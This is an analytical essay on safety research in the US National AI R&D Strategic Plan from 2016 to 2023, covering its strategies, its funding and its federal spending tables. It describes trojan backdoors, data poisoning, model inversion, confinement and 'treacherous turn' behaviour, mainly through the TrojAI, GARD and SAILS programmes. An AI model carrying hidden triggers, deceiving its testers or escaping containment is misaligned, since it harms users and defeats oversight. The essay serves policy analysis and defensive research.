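# Safety and trustworthiness in the US National AI R&D Strategic Plan, 2016 to 2023

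## The 2016 plan and its programme for safety research

The National AI R&D Strategic Plan sets out the US government's priorities for the artificial intelligence research it funds in its own laboratories and at universities and companies. The White House released the first version, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), in October 2016, and updated it in 2019 and 2023. Strategy 4 concerns the safety and security of AI systems in all three versions.

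Four federal bodies are relevant to the plan. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House office that advises the President on science and the research budget. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembles the President's yearly budget request from the agencies' proposals. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which issues the plan, brings agency heads and other officials together to set common research goals. Under the NSTC, the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) coordinates computing research across agencies.

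### Origins

On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, announced a set of workshops and an interagency group on AI. He gave safety as one of the reasons, writing in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House blog post, that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways" and that people were relying on them more and more to advise decisions and run machinery. Fortune (2016) reported plans for four workshops, but OSTP co-hosted five events, including one on AI technology, safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. OSTP also asked the public for comments in June, and Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses in September.

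The interagency group was a new NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI. On 15 June 2016 it directed NITRD to write a research plan. NITRD had no standing group for AI, so it formed a task force led by the heads of two offices that fund research. Lynne Parker headed the Information and Intelligent Systems division of the National Science Foundation (NSF). Jason Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies. Other members came from agencies including the National Institutes of Health, NASA, the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.

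The task force drafted the plan between June and September 2016, according to slides by Garris, the subcommittee's other co-chair, in *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. The slides list sixteen agencies and offices that gave input or approval. The task force drew on the public comments, the published literature, and data that OMB collected from every agency that invests in information technology research.

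### From a priority to a grant

A research priority is funded in several steps. Each agency draws up a budget proposal for the coming fiscal year. OMB reviews the proposals and combines them into the President's request to Congress. Congress then sets each agency's funding in appropriations acts and is not bound by the request. An agency such as NSF then invites research proposals, has experts judge them, and awards grants or contracts.

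NITRD has no money of its own to distribute. As the Congressional Research Service explained in *The Federal NITRD Program*, the "NITRD budget" ($4.49 billion in the estimates for fiscal year 2016) is the total of the computing research funding in each agency's own appropriation.

The plan could therefore influence spending mainly at the start of the process, while agencies wrote their proposals and staff at OMB and OSTP read them. The task force made little use of that opportunity. It set objectives for the executive branch as a whole and wrote that the plan "does not define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies". It gave no agency a sum to spend or an outcome to answer for, so an agency head could change nothing without disobeying an instruction. Bryan Biegel and James Kurose, who co-chaired the NITRD subcommittee, wrote in their covering letter to the National Science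 and Technology Council's plan that agencies would keep pursuing their own priorities while coordinating so that the overall portfolio matched the plan.

Two years later the government asked for advice on updating the plan, and MITRE (2018), a non-profit company that runs research centres for federal agencies, criticised this wording. It considered the 2016 priorities technically sound but said the language "limited its effectiveness" because it reduced the NSTC to following and reporting on what agencies did anyway. MITRE noted that the executive order establishing the NSTC gives it the job of advising OMB's director on agencies' research budgets. It added that the NSTC has been most effective when OSTP and OMB staff backed a government-wide plan during budget season. It recommended turning the strategies into specific outcomes, each with a lead agency, and having a senior committee track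 progress. Agencies would be instructed to support the plan in their budgets, and OSTP and OMB would check that they had.

MITRE did not name any research programme that was lost because of the loose wording, so its claim about effectiveness is only an informed judgement. There is also a case for giving agencies some discretion, since their legal missions differ and Congress ultimately decides their funding. But MITRE's scheme would have made the plan easier to judge afterwards. If NSF had been responsible for a named safety outcome, anyone could later have checked whether NSF had budgeted for it.

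### What the money was for

The task force justified public spending on the assumption that, even as companies invested more in AI, some important areas would still suffer from "the typical underinvestment problem surrounding public goods". A public good here is knowledge that anyone can use once it exists, so the firm that paid for it captures only part of the benefit. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a policy report published alongside the plan, makes the same argument for basic research in general. It cites economic studies that put research spending at a quarter to a half of the level that would be best for growth.

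This seems to fit safety research only in part. AI experts told the OSTP workshops that concern about safety and control was one of the main obstacles to using AI in the real world, so companies have a commercial reason to make their own products reliable. They have much less reason to work on problems that may be decades away, or on methods that would help every competitor equally. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, made roughly this case in a response to the White House. Goodfellow wrote that researchers were only beginning to study how systems could learn what users want, and that public funding could help them start on the problem early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from very capable AI, included the response in its selection, *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The task force did not sort its safety topics by how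 likely industry was to cover them.

The plan puts federal investment in unclassified research on "AI-related technologies" at about $1.1 billion in 2015, and the companion report gives a preliminary figure of $1.2 billion for 2016. Neither figure is broken down by strategy, so there is no 2016 figure for safety research to compare with later spending.

The task force set out seven strategies and noted that their order implied no ranking:

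1. long-term investment in AI research, including research on general-purpose AI
2. methods for collaboration between people and AI systems
3. the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI
4. the safety and security of AI systems
5. shared public datasets and environments for training and testing
6. standards and benchmarks for measuring AI
7. a better understanding of the AI research workforce

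The 2016 plan also addresses safety outside Strategy 4. Under Strategy 3, the task force discussed designs in which a separate monitor judges whether an AI system's actions are legal and ethical. Under Strategy 6, it asked for safety standards covering risk management and hazard analysis. Anyone counting federal safety research has to decide whether to include such work.

The plan ends with two recommendations, the second of which concerns a workforce study. Recommendation 1 comes closest to setting out how the rest of the plan would be carried out. It says that agencies should work through NITRD on an "implementation framework" to help them plan and coordinate research on Strategies 1 to 6, again taking account of each agency's mission and budget. The task force added, with the same hedging as elsewhere in the plan, that new funding programmes "may need to be established" and that NITRD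 "should consider" an interagency working group for AI. The working group was set up, and slides from OSTP (2019) describe it as a "community of practice" for AI experts across the agencies.

### Strategy 4

The task force called the lack of methods for ensuring safe and predictable performance a critical gap in AI technology. Strategy 4, about three pages long, starts from the principle that before an AI system goes into widespread use, people need assurance that it will operate safely, securely and under control. Four things make that assurance hard to get.

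- **Complex and uncertain environments.** Designers cannot test every situation a system will meet. The National Science and Technology Council's companion report has a good example from driving: a skilled driver will sometimes cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident, and a self-driving car has to handle many such rare cases.
- **Emergent behaviour.** A system that goes on learning after its release may end up behaving in ways that depend mostly on what it picked up unsupervised.
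- **Goal misspecification.** The goal in the program may differ from the goal the programmer had in mind. In a public comment that MIRI excerpted, Alex Kozak of X, formerly Google X, mentioned a cleaning robot that covers up messes when it should clean them.
- **Human-machine interactions.** Performance depends on the people involved, so the same system may be safe with an attentive operator and dangerous with a distracted one.

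The task force credited this list to a 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems. It then named five lines of research.

The first is explainability. Many algorithms, including deep neural networks, give users no reasons for their results, which is a serious problem for a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, show their reasoning but are generally less accurate. The task force wanted systems that can explain their results, but did not say how much accuracy might be worth giving up for this.

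Trust, the next of the five, is the vaguest. Complex systems that people trust, such as the manual controls of a car, tend to be transparent, credible, auditable, reliable and recoverable, meaning that users can take back control when they want it. Designers are supposed to build such systems, and operators are supposed to train on them properly. This is a fair description of the goal, but it gives researchers few problems to work on.

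Verification and validation have more definite meanings. Verification establishes that a system meets its formal specification, and validation establishes that it meets the user's actual needs. An autopilot could meet its specification in full and still be no help to a pilot. The task force asked for new ways to detect that an AI system is malfunctioning, find the cause and repair it. Systems that run alone for long periods might have to do all of this themselves.

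The plan's discussion of security against attack focuses on adversarial machine learning, the study of how an attacker can compromise an AI system. Attackers may contaminate the training data, modify the algorithm, or make small changes to an object so that the system fails to recognise it, as with prosthetics that fool facial recognition. The task force left ordinary computer security to a separate federal plan.

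The two projects showcased in these pages are slightly odd choices, because they use AI to make something else safer or more secure and do little to establish that an AI system is itself safe, which is the subject of Strategy 4. One is NASA's Inductive Monitoring System, software from 2003 that detects anomalies in machinery. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing it on a C-130 transport plane and almost immediately saved ten times as much in maintenance and delays. The other is DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, in which AI agents analysed and countered cyber attacks on their own. If agencies counted projects like these as safety research, the total could grow without any progress on the problems listed above.

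### The long-term paragraph

The task force wrote two sentences on the fifth line of research, "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It first raised the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers, and then asked for research on four safeguards. It gave no examples, so the ones below are only illustrations.

*Self-monitoring architectures* would check that a system still behaves as its designers originally intended. Suppose a warehouse program rewrites its own route planner every night. A separate component could check each new set of routes against the designers' rules, such as keeping fire exits clear, and stop the program if the routes break them. This works only if the designers specified the rules well and the program cannot rewrite the monitor.

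*Confinement strategies* would keep a system from getting out while people are evaluating it. Testers might run it on computers with no network connection and pass on only the outputs they have read. But an isolated system may not behave as it would in normal use.

In *value learning*, a system infers what its users want instead of relying on complete instructions. A household robot might see its owner step carefully around a child's half-built tower and conclude that it should leave the tower alone. But people are inconsistent, so a system that watches someone on a diet buy cake every evening could conclude that the person wants more cake. In a comment that MIRI excerpted, Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute singled out the difficulty of learning from users who are not perfectly rational.

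*Value frameworks provably resistant to self-modification* are the most demanding item. For example, a payments system might be allowed to rewrite its own code to run faster, but never to move money without approval. Its designers would want a mathematical proof that no rewrite, even many generations later, could remove the approval rule. Testing the current version would not be enough, because the proof has to cover versions that do not exist yet.

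The task force framed the long-term problem narrowly by tying all four safeguards to self-modifying software. A system that never modifies its own code can still learn the wrong values or need confinement during testing.

The plan's footnote to Strategy 4 cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues tried to turn worries about AI accidents into ordinary machine learning research. The paper sets out five problems: how to make a system avoid harmful side effects, not exploit loopholes in its reward, behave well without constant supervision, explore without doing damage, and cope with conditions unlike those of its training. The same footnote lists "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, an article by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz on the rise of concerns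 about AI, and a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposed responses to catastrophic risk from general AI.

Strategy 4 covers problems similar to some of those in "Concrete Problems." It discusses goal misspecification, which includes reward loopholes, and it raises unfamiliar conditions under complex environments. It has no separate heading for safe exploration or for supervising increasingly independent systems. It also has none for interruptibility, the problem of building a system that has no incentive to resist being switched off. Bostrom's comment to the White House had listed interruptibility as one of four "shovel ready" topics. Strategy 4 comes closest to it in the remark that trusted systems let users recover control.

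Commenters disagreed about how much any of this mattered. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, urged the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering, but in the same response reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, dismissed doomsday scenarios as science fiction.

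The National Science and Technology Council took a middle position. According to the passage of its companion report that MIRI reproduced, general AI was at least decades away and long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy". The Council thought the best preparation was to address existing security, privacy and safety risks, and also to fund research on more advanced AI and on ways to handle the problems it might bring. MIRI called the result very promising. The plan gave two sentences of topics for the recommended research and set aside no money for it.

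## The 2019 update and the research programmes credited to it

The Trump administration kept the 2016 plan and in August 2018 directed the Select Committee on AI, a group of agency heads under the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), to update it. A month later, NITRD's coordination office asked the public whether any of the seven strategies needed revising or replacing. It received nearly 50 responses from researchers, professional societies, civil society groups and others, and according to the NSTC, none called for dropping a strategy.

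Many respondents wanted more investment in applications such as healthcare and manufacturing. Another common request was for trustworthy AI, by which they meant fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. That overlaps with safety research, but an agency could meet the request without funding any work on problems such as goal misspecification.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was more specific about safety. In the response that opens NITRD's *AI RFI Responses* (2018), it repeated its call for a discipline of AI safety engineering, which it said could learn from other kinds of engineering. It warned that formal verification, which relies on mathematical proof, has limits for systems that keep learning after release, and said such systems might need to monitor themselves. It was also concerned that AI systems can make decisions faster and in greater numbers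 than people can check. It suggested that the government consider capping the speed and scale of such decisions in some settings, and gave high-speed trading as an example of the danger.

One of these ideas seems to have reached the final text. The Council wrote that trustworthy AI might benefit from safety practices developed for "non-AI autonomous or semi-autonomous systems", which is close to the association's wording. It did not adopt the proposal for a new discipline. The Council limited the update to research priorities, which excluded caps on automated decisions because they would have been regulation. This limit also excluded a request from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. According to EPIC's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019), the group wanted national policy to incorporate the Universal Guidelines for Artificial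 Intelligence, a set of principles for designing and using AI.

MITRE's criticism of the loose wording had little visible effect. In the covering letter, Michael Kratsios, the President's deputy assistant for technology policy, repeated the 2016 disclaimer about agencies' research agendas and added only that the plan sets an expectation for the overall portfolio.

The Council published the update on 21 June 2019. It reprinted the 2016 text of all seven strategies, warned that some details might be out of date, and put the new material in a shaded box at the top of each strategy. It also added Strategy 8, on government partnerships with companies, universities and allies, because many respondents wanted closer work with industry.

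### The new text of Strategy 4

In the box above Strategy 4, the Council wrote that researchers had learned a lot about AI safety and security since 2016, but that much of what they had learned was about new problems. The Council named three. Attackers can make a system do the wrong thing with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. They can make it learn the wrong thing by poisoning its training data, or reveal the wrong thing through model inversion, which reconstructs private training data from the system's outputs. The Council wrote that technical solutions "remain elusive".

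The 2019 update called for safety work to cover a system's whole life, from design to monitoring in use, because a weakness in an AI component passes to any larger system that contains it. It also called for new methods of testing and formal verification to establish that a system does what it is supposed to do "and no more", and for research into algorithms with provable guarantees against whole classes of attacker. The request for provable guarantees goes further than the 2016 text, which described adversarial machine learning mainly as a field for studying how attacks work.

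The most forward-looking passage is about the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI". The Council wanted methods for making all four safe and secure that would scale with the capability and complexity of AI. It also asked for new metrics and "control frameworks" for increasingly powerful systems. It did not define containment. The word could mean isolating a system during tests or limiting what a released system can reach, which are quite different research problems.

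Later in the same strategy, the Council reprinted the two sentences on long-term safety and value alignment unchanged. This older text treats confinement as a safeguard for software that rewrites itself, whereas the box treats containment as a need for AI in general that becomes more pressing as capability grows. The box doesn't mention value learning, and the footnote on safety research lists the same four works as in 2016, so the part of the plan that deals with alignment reflects none of the research from the intervening three years.

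### Executive Order 13859

The update had more political support than its predecessor. On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under the order, the heads of agencies that fund or carry out AI research "shall consider AI as an agency R&D priority" and take that priority into account when they prepare budget proposals, starting with fiscal year 2020.

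The order also requires agency heads to send OMB and OSTP their plans for achieving the priority each year, after the President's budget request goes to Congress. Within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, they must identify the programmes the priority applies to and estimate the spending on each. Both reports go through NITRD, and they led to the government's regular accounts of AI research spending.

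Under the order, agencies were to treat AI as a priority "as appropriate to their respective agencies' missions", and to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization". The order sets no minimum, so an agency head could decide that the existing budget was already appropriate. It also leaves OMB's budget powers unchanged and is subject to the availability of appropriations. The National Law Review reported that a senior official had told the Associated Press that Congress would have to provide the money. The American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed the level of research spending among the big questions still unsettled.

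The order also gives safety research no specific priority, because it prioritises AI research as a whole and never mentions the plan or its strategies. An agency could have complied by spending its entire AI budget on faster image recognition. The plan gained influence only indirectly, as the government's published account of which AI research was worth funding.

The update describes three tiers of officials who carry it out. At the top, the Select Committee advises the administration on priorities. Below it, the NSTC's subcommittee on machine learning and AI handles operations and maintains the plan. The third tier is the AI working group, whose programme managers coordinate research across agencies and report spending through NITRD. The Select Committee was senior enough to do the tracking that MITRE had recommended, but its listed duties of advising, planning and coordinating do not include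 checking whether agencies had funded a given strategy.

### The programmes listed under Strategy 4

A sidebar in the Strategy 4 box lists efforts that agencies had begun since 2016. Two of the entries are not research programmes. One is a Defense Department commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety". The other is the Transportation Department's *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, guidance from October 2018 on bringing automated vehicles safely into the transport system. It invited companies to publish voluntary assessments of how they build safety into design and testing, and fourteen had done so by May 2019. The guidance may well have been useful, but it gives no indication of how much safety research the government was funding, and the Council had said the update would not deal with policy.

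The other three entries are research programmes, all from IARPA or DARPA.

IARPA's Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (**SAILS**) programme dealt with privacy. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) describes two attacks the programme was meant to resist. In model inversion, an attacker might query a face recognition system until it produces a likeness of someone in its training data. In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training data, but that can be damaging if the data came from a clinic for one disease. According to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*, IARPA posted a draft announcement on 11 December 2018 and invited potential bidders to a meeting the following February. After that, SAILS is the hardest of the three programmes to follow, because no budget figure or final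 report is readily available.

The second IARPA programme, **TrojAI**, aimed to detect hidden sabotage in AI models. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), issued on 2 May, illustrates the problem with the example of a traffic sign. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to a car's training data, labelled as speed limit signs. The finished system passes every ordinary test, but when the attacker puts a sticky note on a real stop sign, the car drives through. Buyers of AI systems rarely see the training data, so IARPA wanted software that could inspect a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained such a trojan.

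To test the research teams' software, an independent team trained sets of clean and sabotaged models, gave some to the research teams as examples, and kept others secret. In the first stage, the software was to have a day to judge 100 secret models, about fifteen minutes for each. IARPA planned a two-year effort, started work in 2020, and in 2022 extended it to more kinds of AI and to the removal of trojans. Test rounds continued until late 2024.

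*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), IARPA's final report on the programme, describes mixed results. Two approaches worked to some degree. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It is fast but less effective on large models. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful. Neither carried over easily from images to language, and nobody found a way to be certain that a trojan was gone.

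In a round on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from sabotaged ones. Every trigger in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. In a follow-up experiment, the testers tried the same detectors on twelve models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case performance fell to roughly random guessing. An attacker who accepts some failures may therefore be much harder to catch, although less reliable triggers made little difference on an earlier question-answering task.

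**GARD.** DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme dealt with attacks that cause a model to make mistakes, either by altering its inputs during use or by poisoning its training data. DARPA (2019) cited an altered stop sign that a system read as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences tended to stop one known attack but fail against others. DARPA's 12 February solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), therefore asked for 48 months of work on a theory of what makes systems vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and a shared testbed.

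It also set numerical targets. The main score is (M − P) / (N − P), where N is a system's accuracy without an attack, P is its accuracy under attack, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence. If an attack cut accuracy from 90 to 10 per cent, the defence would have to raise it above 34 per cent to meet the first-phase target for images, a score above 0.3. To meet the final target, a score above 0.95, it would have to raise accuracy above 86 per cent.

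DARPA chose Intel and Georgia Tech to lead one team in what Intel (2020) described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The programme's public products include Armory, a testbed for trying defences against known attacks. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD and that the programme helped to mature (DARPA, 2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that some of the tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was due to be over. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, called the defences state of the art, but that only compares them with other defences and doesn't show whether any team reached 0.95.

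All three programmes assume an adversary. None funds work on value alignment or studies systems that pursue the wrong goal because their designers specified it badly. DARPA excluded general robustness to noise from GARD's scope. TrojAI comes closest to the long-term problem, because a model that behaves well in testing and badly when a cue appears would be dangerous whether an attacker or the training process had produced it. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop trojan-like weaknesses by accident, and recommend future work on "treacherous turn" behaviour, where a system cooperates until it has a reason to stop. But the finding was a by-product of security research, and the recommendation came after the programme had finished.

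### Did the plan cause them?

The Council wrote that agencies had "initiated efforts supporting Strategy 4", which could mean that the strategy prompted the work or only that the work fits under its heading. IARPA and DARPA had announced all three programmes by February 2019, before the update, so only the 2016 version of the plan could have prompted them.

The 2016 plan may have influenced these programmes. It called for research on adversarial machine learning, and Jason Matheny was running IARPA when he co-led the task force that wrote it. Matheny could have taken the plan's priorities back to IARPA, but he could also have brought IARPA's interests into the plan. In the 2019 update, the Council was probably describing, in part, what agencies had already decided to do. The three headline problems in the update's box are adversarial examples, data poisoning and model inversion, which match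 GARD, TrojAI and SAILS almost one for one.

In their own documents, DARPA bases its technical case for GARD on the growing sophistication of attacks, and the Army Research Office bases its case for TrojAI on untrustworthy data and suppliers. Neither document cites the plan. In the budget justification that DefenseScoop quotes, the reason for GARD is that existing defences are brittle. Reese and colleagues trace TrojAI to an emerging threat to the intelligence agencies.

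This is not conclusive. Solicitations are written for researchers, who care about the technical problem, and a programme manager could still have used the plan to win approval inside the agency. DARPA also excluded privacy and model inversion from GARD two months after IARPA had announced SAILS, which hints at the coordination the plan was meant to encourage. However, DARPA's stated reason was that GARD concerned attacks that make systems behave incorrectly, and GARD did overlap with TrojAI on poisoned training data.

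NITRD's later *2016–2019 Progress Report* also cannot show which projects would have gone ahead without a plan. It groups agencies' research under the eight strategies, which shows which topics received attention. It describes the 2019 plan as guiding federal investment, although that plan appeared only near the end of the period.

Better evidence would look like DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026), which covers a later programme on interpretability, control and robustness. In it, DARPA says it took these priorities from America's AI Action Plan, a 2025 White House policy document, and cites the page. The quoted passage calls for a DARPA-led programme on those three subjects.

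## How AI research spending has been counted since 2019

NITRD's budget supplement, an annual report to Congress, has included a table of AI research spending since September 2019. Agencies sort the spending in that table by area of computing, and safety isn't one of the areas. The table therefore can't show whether safety research took a growing share of federal AI spending, as it should have if agencies had acted on Strategy 4.

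### How a project becomes a number

Agencies report their computing research to NITRD under subject headings called Program Component Areas. There are currently twelve, including robotics, cybersecurity and privacy, and large-scale data management. NITRD added AI as an area for fiscal year 2020, after Executive Order 13859 required agencies to account for their AI spending.

Agencies classify each piece of research by its main subject. If the subject is AI, the agency reports the money under the AI heading, and NITRD calls it Core AI. If the subject is something else, the agency reports all the money under that other heading and separately reports the part that supports AI research. NITRD calls these parts the AI Crosscut. The AI total is Core AI plus the AI Crosscut.

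Suppose NASA spends $4 million on a robot arm, including $1 million on machine vision research. The full $4 million goes under robotics, and the $1 million also appears in the AI table as AI Crosscut. Adding the AI and robotics totals would therefore count that $1 million twice.

The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019) gives examples of how research is classified. General methods for machine vision are Core AI, but a robot that uses machine vision belongs under robotics. Research on security problems that only AI systems have, such as attacks that exploit badly set goals, is Core AI. AI research that supports cybersecurity goes under cybersecurity, and cybersecurity research with no AI in it is left out of the AI total. So a study of how an attacker could trick a delivery robot into pursuing the wrong goal would be Core AI,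 along with computer chips designed for neural networks, while a study of how machine learning could spot intruders on a network would be AI Crosscut.

The Council's examples give no formula for working out how much of a mixed project is AI. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) appears to use a fixed percentage. In the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), AI makes up 30.5 per cent of NIH's spending on large-scale data management in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), the share is 40.3 per cent in all three years covered. Both documents include 2024, and NIH's AI spending under data management for that year rose from $399.7 million in the first to $535.2 million in the second. That is an increase of a third, while the figure for all its data management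 spending rose by about 1 per cent. The tables don't show why. NIH may have found that it was funding more AI research than it had expected, or it may have started to define AI more broadly.

### What the National AI Initiative Act requires

The reports began under an executive order, which a later president could have revoked, but Congress put them into law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022), the Act requires the White House to send Congress AI budget and programme information with the President's annual request. The information must include a summary budget for the previous, current and proposed fiscal years, and a breakdown of spending on the National AI Research Institutes, a group of university research centres led by NSF.

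The Act also requires the government to renew the plan. In November 2022 the Council wrote that it was updating the 2019 version "as required by" the Act. The plan and the spending reports therefore share a legal basis, but the Council describes no requirement to break down spending by strategy.

The breakdown for the institutes is of little help in measuring safety spending because it divides the $118.5 million for 2023 by agency, not by subject. Trustworthy AI was one of eleven research themes in the 2022 document, alongside subjects such as agriculture and physics. The word "trustworthy" also doesn't reliably identify safety research, since one institute works on trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography.

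### The totals

Each supplement covers three fiscal years, each at a different stage. The request is what the President asked for, the enacted figure reflects what Congress provided, and the actual figure is the agencies' final account. The table below gives the AI totals in millions of dollars. Most come from the supplements, but the 2021 request comes from NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, and the 2022 actual, 2023 enacted and 2024 request figures come from an NITRD web page.

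| Fiscal year | Request | Enacted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 973.5* | about 1,118* | – |
| 2021 | 1,502.5* | – | 2,409.6 |
| 2022 | about 1,700* | 2,550.3 | 2,914.1 |
| 2023 | 2,647.3 | 2,949.2 | 3,121.9 |
| 2024 | 3,085.8 | 2,977.5 | 3,911.3† |
| 2025 | 3,316.1 | 4,191.3† | – |
| 2026 | 2,822.8 | – | – |

*Excludes defence agencies. †Includes supplemental funding, which the other totals leave out.

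Three of these figures are calculated from published ones. The 2020 enacted figure is based on NITRD's statement that the 2021 request was 34.4 per cent higher. The 2024 actual and 2025 enacted figures are the sums of Core AI and AI Crosscut in the 2026 document, where the Council gives a combined total only for its 2026 request.

The total for 2024 grew by $934 million, or nearly a third, between the enacted and actual figures. Supplemental funding explains some of this, including $78.3 million of Core AI at NSF and the Food and Drug Administration. NIH's higher percentage for data management accounts for roughly another $130 million. The National Science and Technology Council also says that agencies tend to spend more than they requested on high-priority subjects because they receive and fund more proposals. That is a plausible explanation, but at least some of the growth seems to come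 from changes in counting.

The 2026 request is about a third below the 2025 figure, but it is a poor guide to what agencies will spend because Congress rejected some of the largest cuts. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, the administration requested between $27 billion and $30 billion for NIH as a whole, and Congress provided about $47.5 billion. Congress also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) more than twice the request. NIH accounts for over a third of the proposed cut in AI research spending, so the actual 2026 total may well be much higher than the $2.8 billion requested.

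Government Executive (2026) reported that the administration's request for 2027 would maintain AI research funding "at key agencies" and put $1.2 billion into AI at the Department of Energy. These are budget announcements and don't use NITRD's categories, so they can't be added to the table.

The Council also publishes the supplements late. The 2025 edition came out in November 2024, a month after the fiscal year had begun, and the 2026 edition in May 2026, more than halfway through the fiscal year. By then, a committee that noticed a gap in safety research could do little to change that year's request.

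### Defence spending

The series has included defence agencies since November 2022. In the first AI report, the Council gave no AI figures for the Defense Department or DARPA because they were "not publicly available". A few partial figures appeared elsewhere, such as the $459 million for DARPA's AI research in the White House's account of the 2021 budget.

When the National Science and Technology Council added defence in 2022, it published totals with and without it. For 2021, the actual figure was $2,409.6 million with defence and $1,753.7 million without it. The larger figure is probably incomplete, because the Army is listed at zero for 2021 but $75.3 million for 2022. Federal Budget IQ, a budget analysis service, also warned that the 2022 totals lacked complete Defense Department reporting.

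NITRD still introduces its table of AI spending with the word "nondefense", and its bulletin announcing the 2025 dashboard does the same, but the label is out of date. The $3,121.9 million for 2023 includes $650.9 million from DARPA, the military services and other defence offices, leaving $2,471.0 million from all other agencies.

IARPA has no row in the AI tables for 2020, 2023, 2025 or 2026, and the first AI total, $973.5 million, included no figures from IARPA or DARPA. These gaps matter for Strategy 4 because all three research programmes that the 2019 plan credited to it belonged to one of these two agencies.

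The first report has the same problem. The National Science and Technology Council listed six programmes under the heading "Improve the safety and security of AI systems". Three of them, SAILS, TrojAI and DARPA's Explainable AI programme, came from agencies with no AI figure in the budget table.

### Why the 2015 figure doesn't fit

The 2016 plan put federal AI research spending at about $1.1 billion in 2015. That figure cannot be the starting point for the table, because the Council said in 2019 that its new figures were "not comparable to any prior-year reports of AI investments". It had redefined the scope of AI and changed how agencies reported their spending.

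Comparing the figures despite this warning gives contradictory results. Compared with the 2015 figure, the 2020 request looks like a cut of more than a tenth. Yet Federal News Network reported in 2019 that the same request was nearly double what the government had spent three years earlier, which would mean about half a billion dollars in 2016. The government's own preliminary figure for 2016 was $1.2 billion. These numbers presumably measure different things, so they can't be used to establish a trend.

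Comparisons within the series also need care, because NITRD added an area for electronics in 2022 and revised the definitions of most areas for 2023. Comparing years within a single supplement is safest, although even then a fixed percentage like NIH's can hide a real change.

### Looking for safety research in the 2023 figures

The National Science and Technology Council gives the fullest breakdown for fiscal year 2023. Of the $3,121.9 million that agencies reported as actual spending, $1,914.2 million was Core AI and $1,207.7 million was AI Crosscut, which was spread over eleven areas. Two of these areas may include safety work: cybersecurity and privacy, with $84.4 million of AI spending, and software productivity, sustainability and quality, with $85.1 million. Together they account for $169.5 million, or 5.4 per cent of the total.

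The $85.1 million in the software column can't be treated as the safety budget, even though verification work would seem to belong there. NIH reported $69.5 million of it, some of which may have gone to making medical AI reliable and some to ordinary research software that happens to use AI. The table lists only the agency and the area, so it doesn't show how the money was divided between these uses.

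The cybersecurity column includes spending on AI that defends computer networks, which is a poor measure of work on making AI itself safe. The column's total also depends heavily on how one department classifies its work. In its request for 2023, the science directorate of the Department of Homeland Security put $29.0 million under Core AI and nothing in the AI Crosscut for cybersecurity. Its actual figures for that year put $2.2 million under Core AI and $35.2 million under cybersecurity. That $35.2 million is more than the whole increase in the government's AI spending under cybersecurity, which rose from $51.3 million in the request to $84.4 million in the actual figures. The directorate may have changed its research, but reclassification seems more likely to explain most of the shift.

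Much of the research that Strategy 4 describes is probably counted under Core AI, where the Council's rules place work on flaws in an AI system's goals. NSF was the largest contributor to Core AI in 2023, with $537.7 million, but the table does not show how much of that went to safety. Other safety work could be counted under robotics or under human interaction, where a project on keeping operators attentive would fit.

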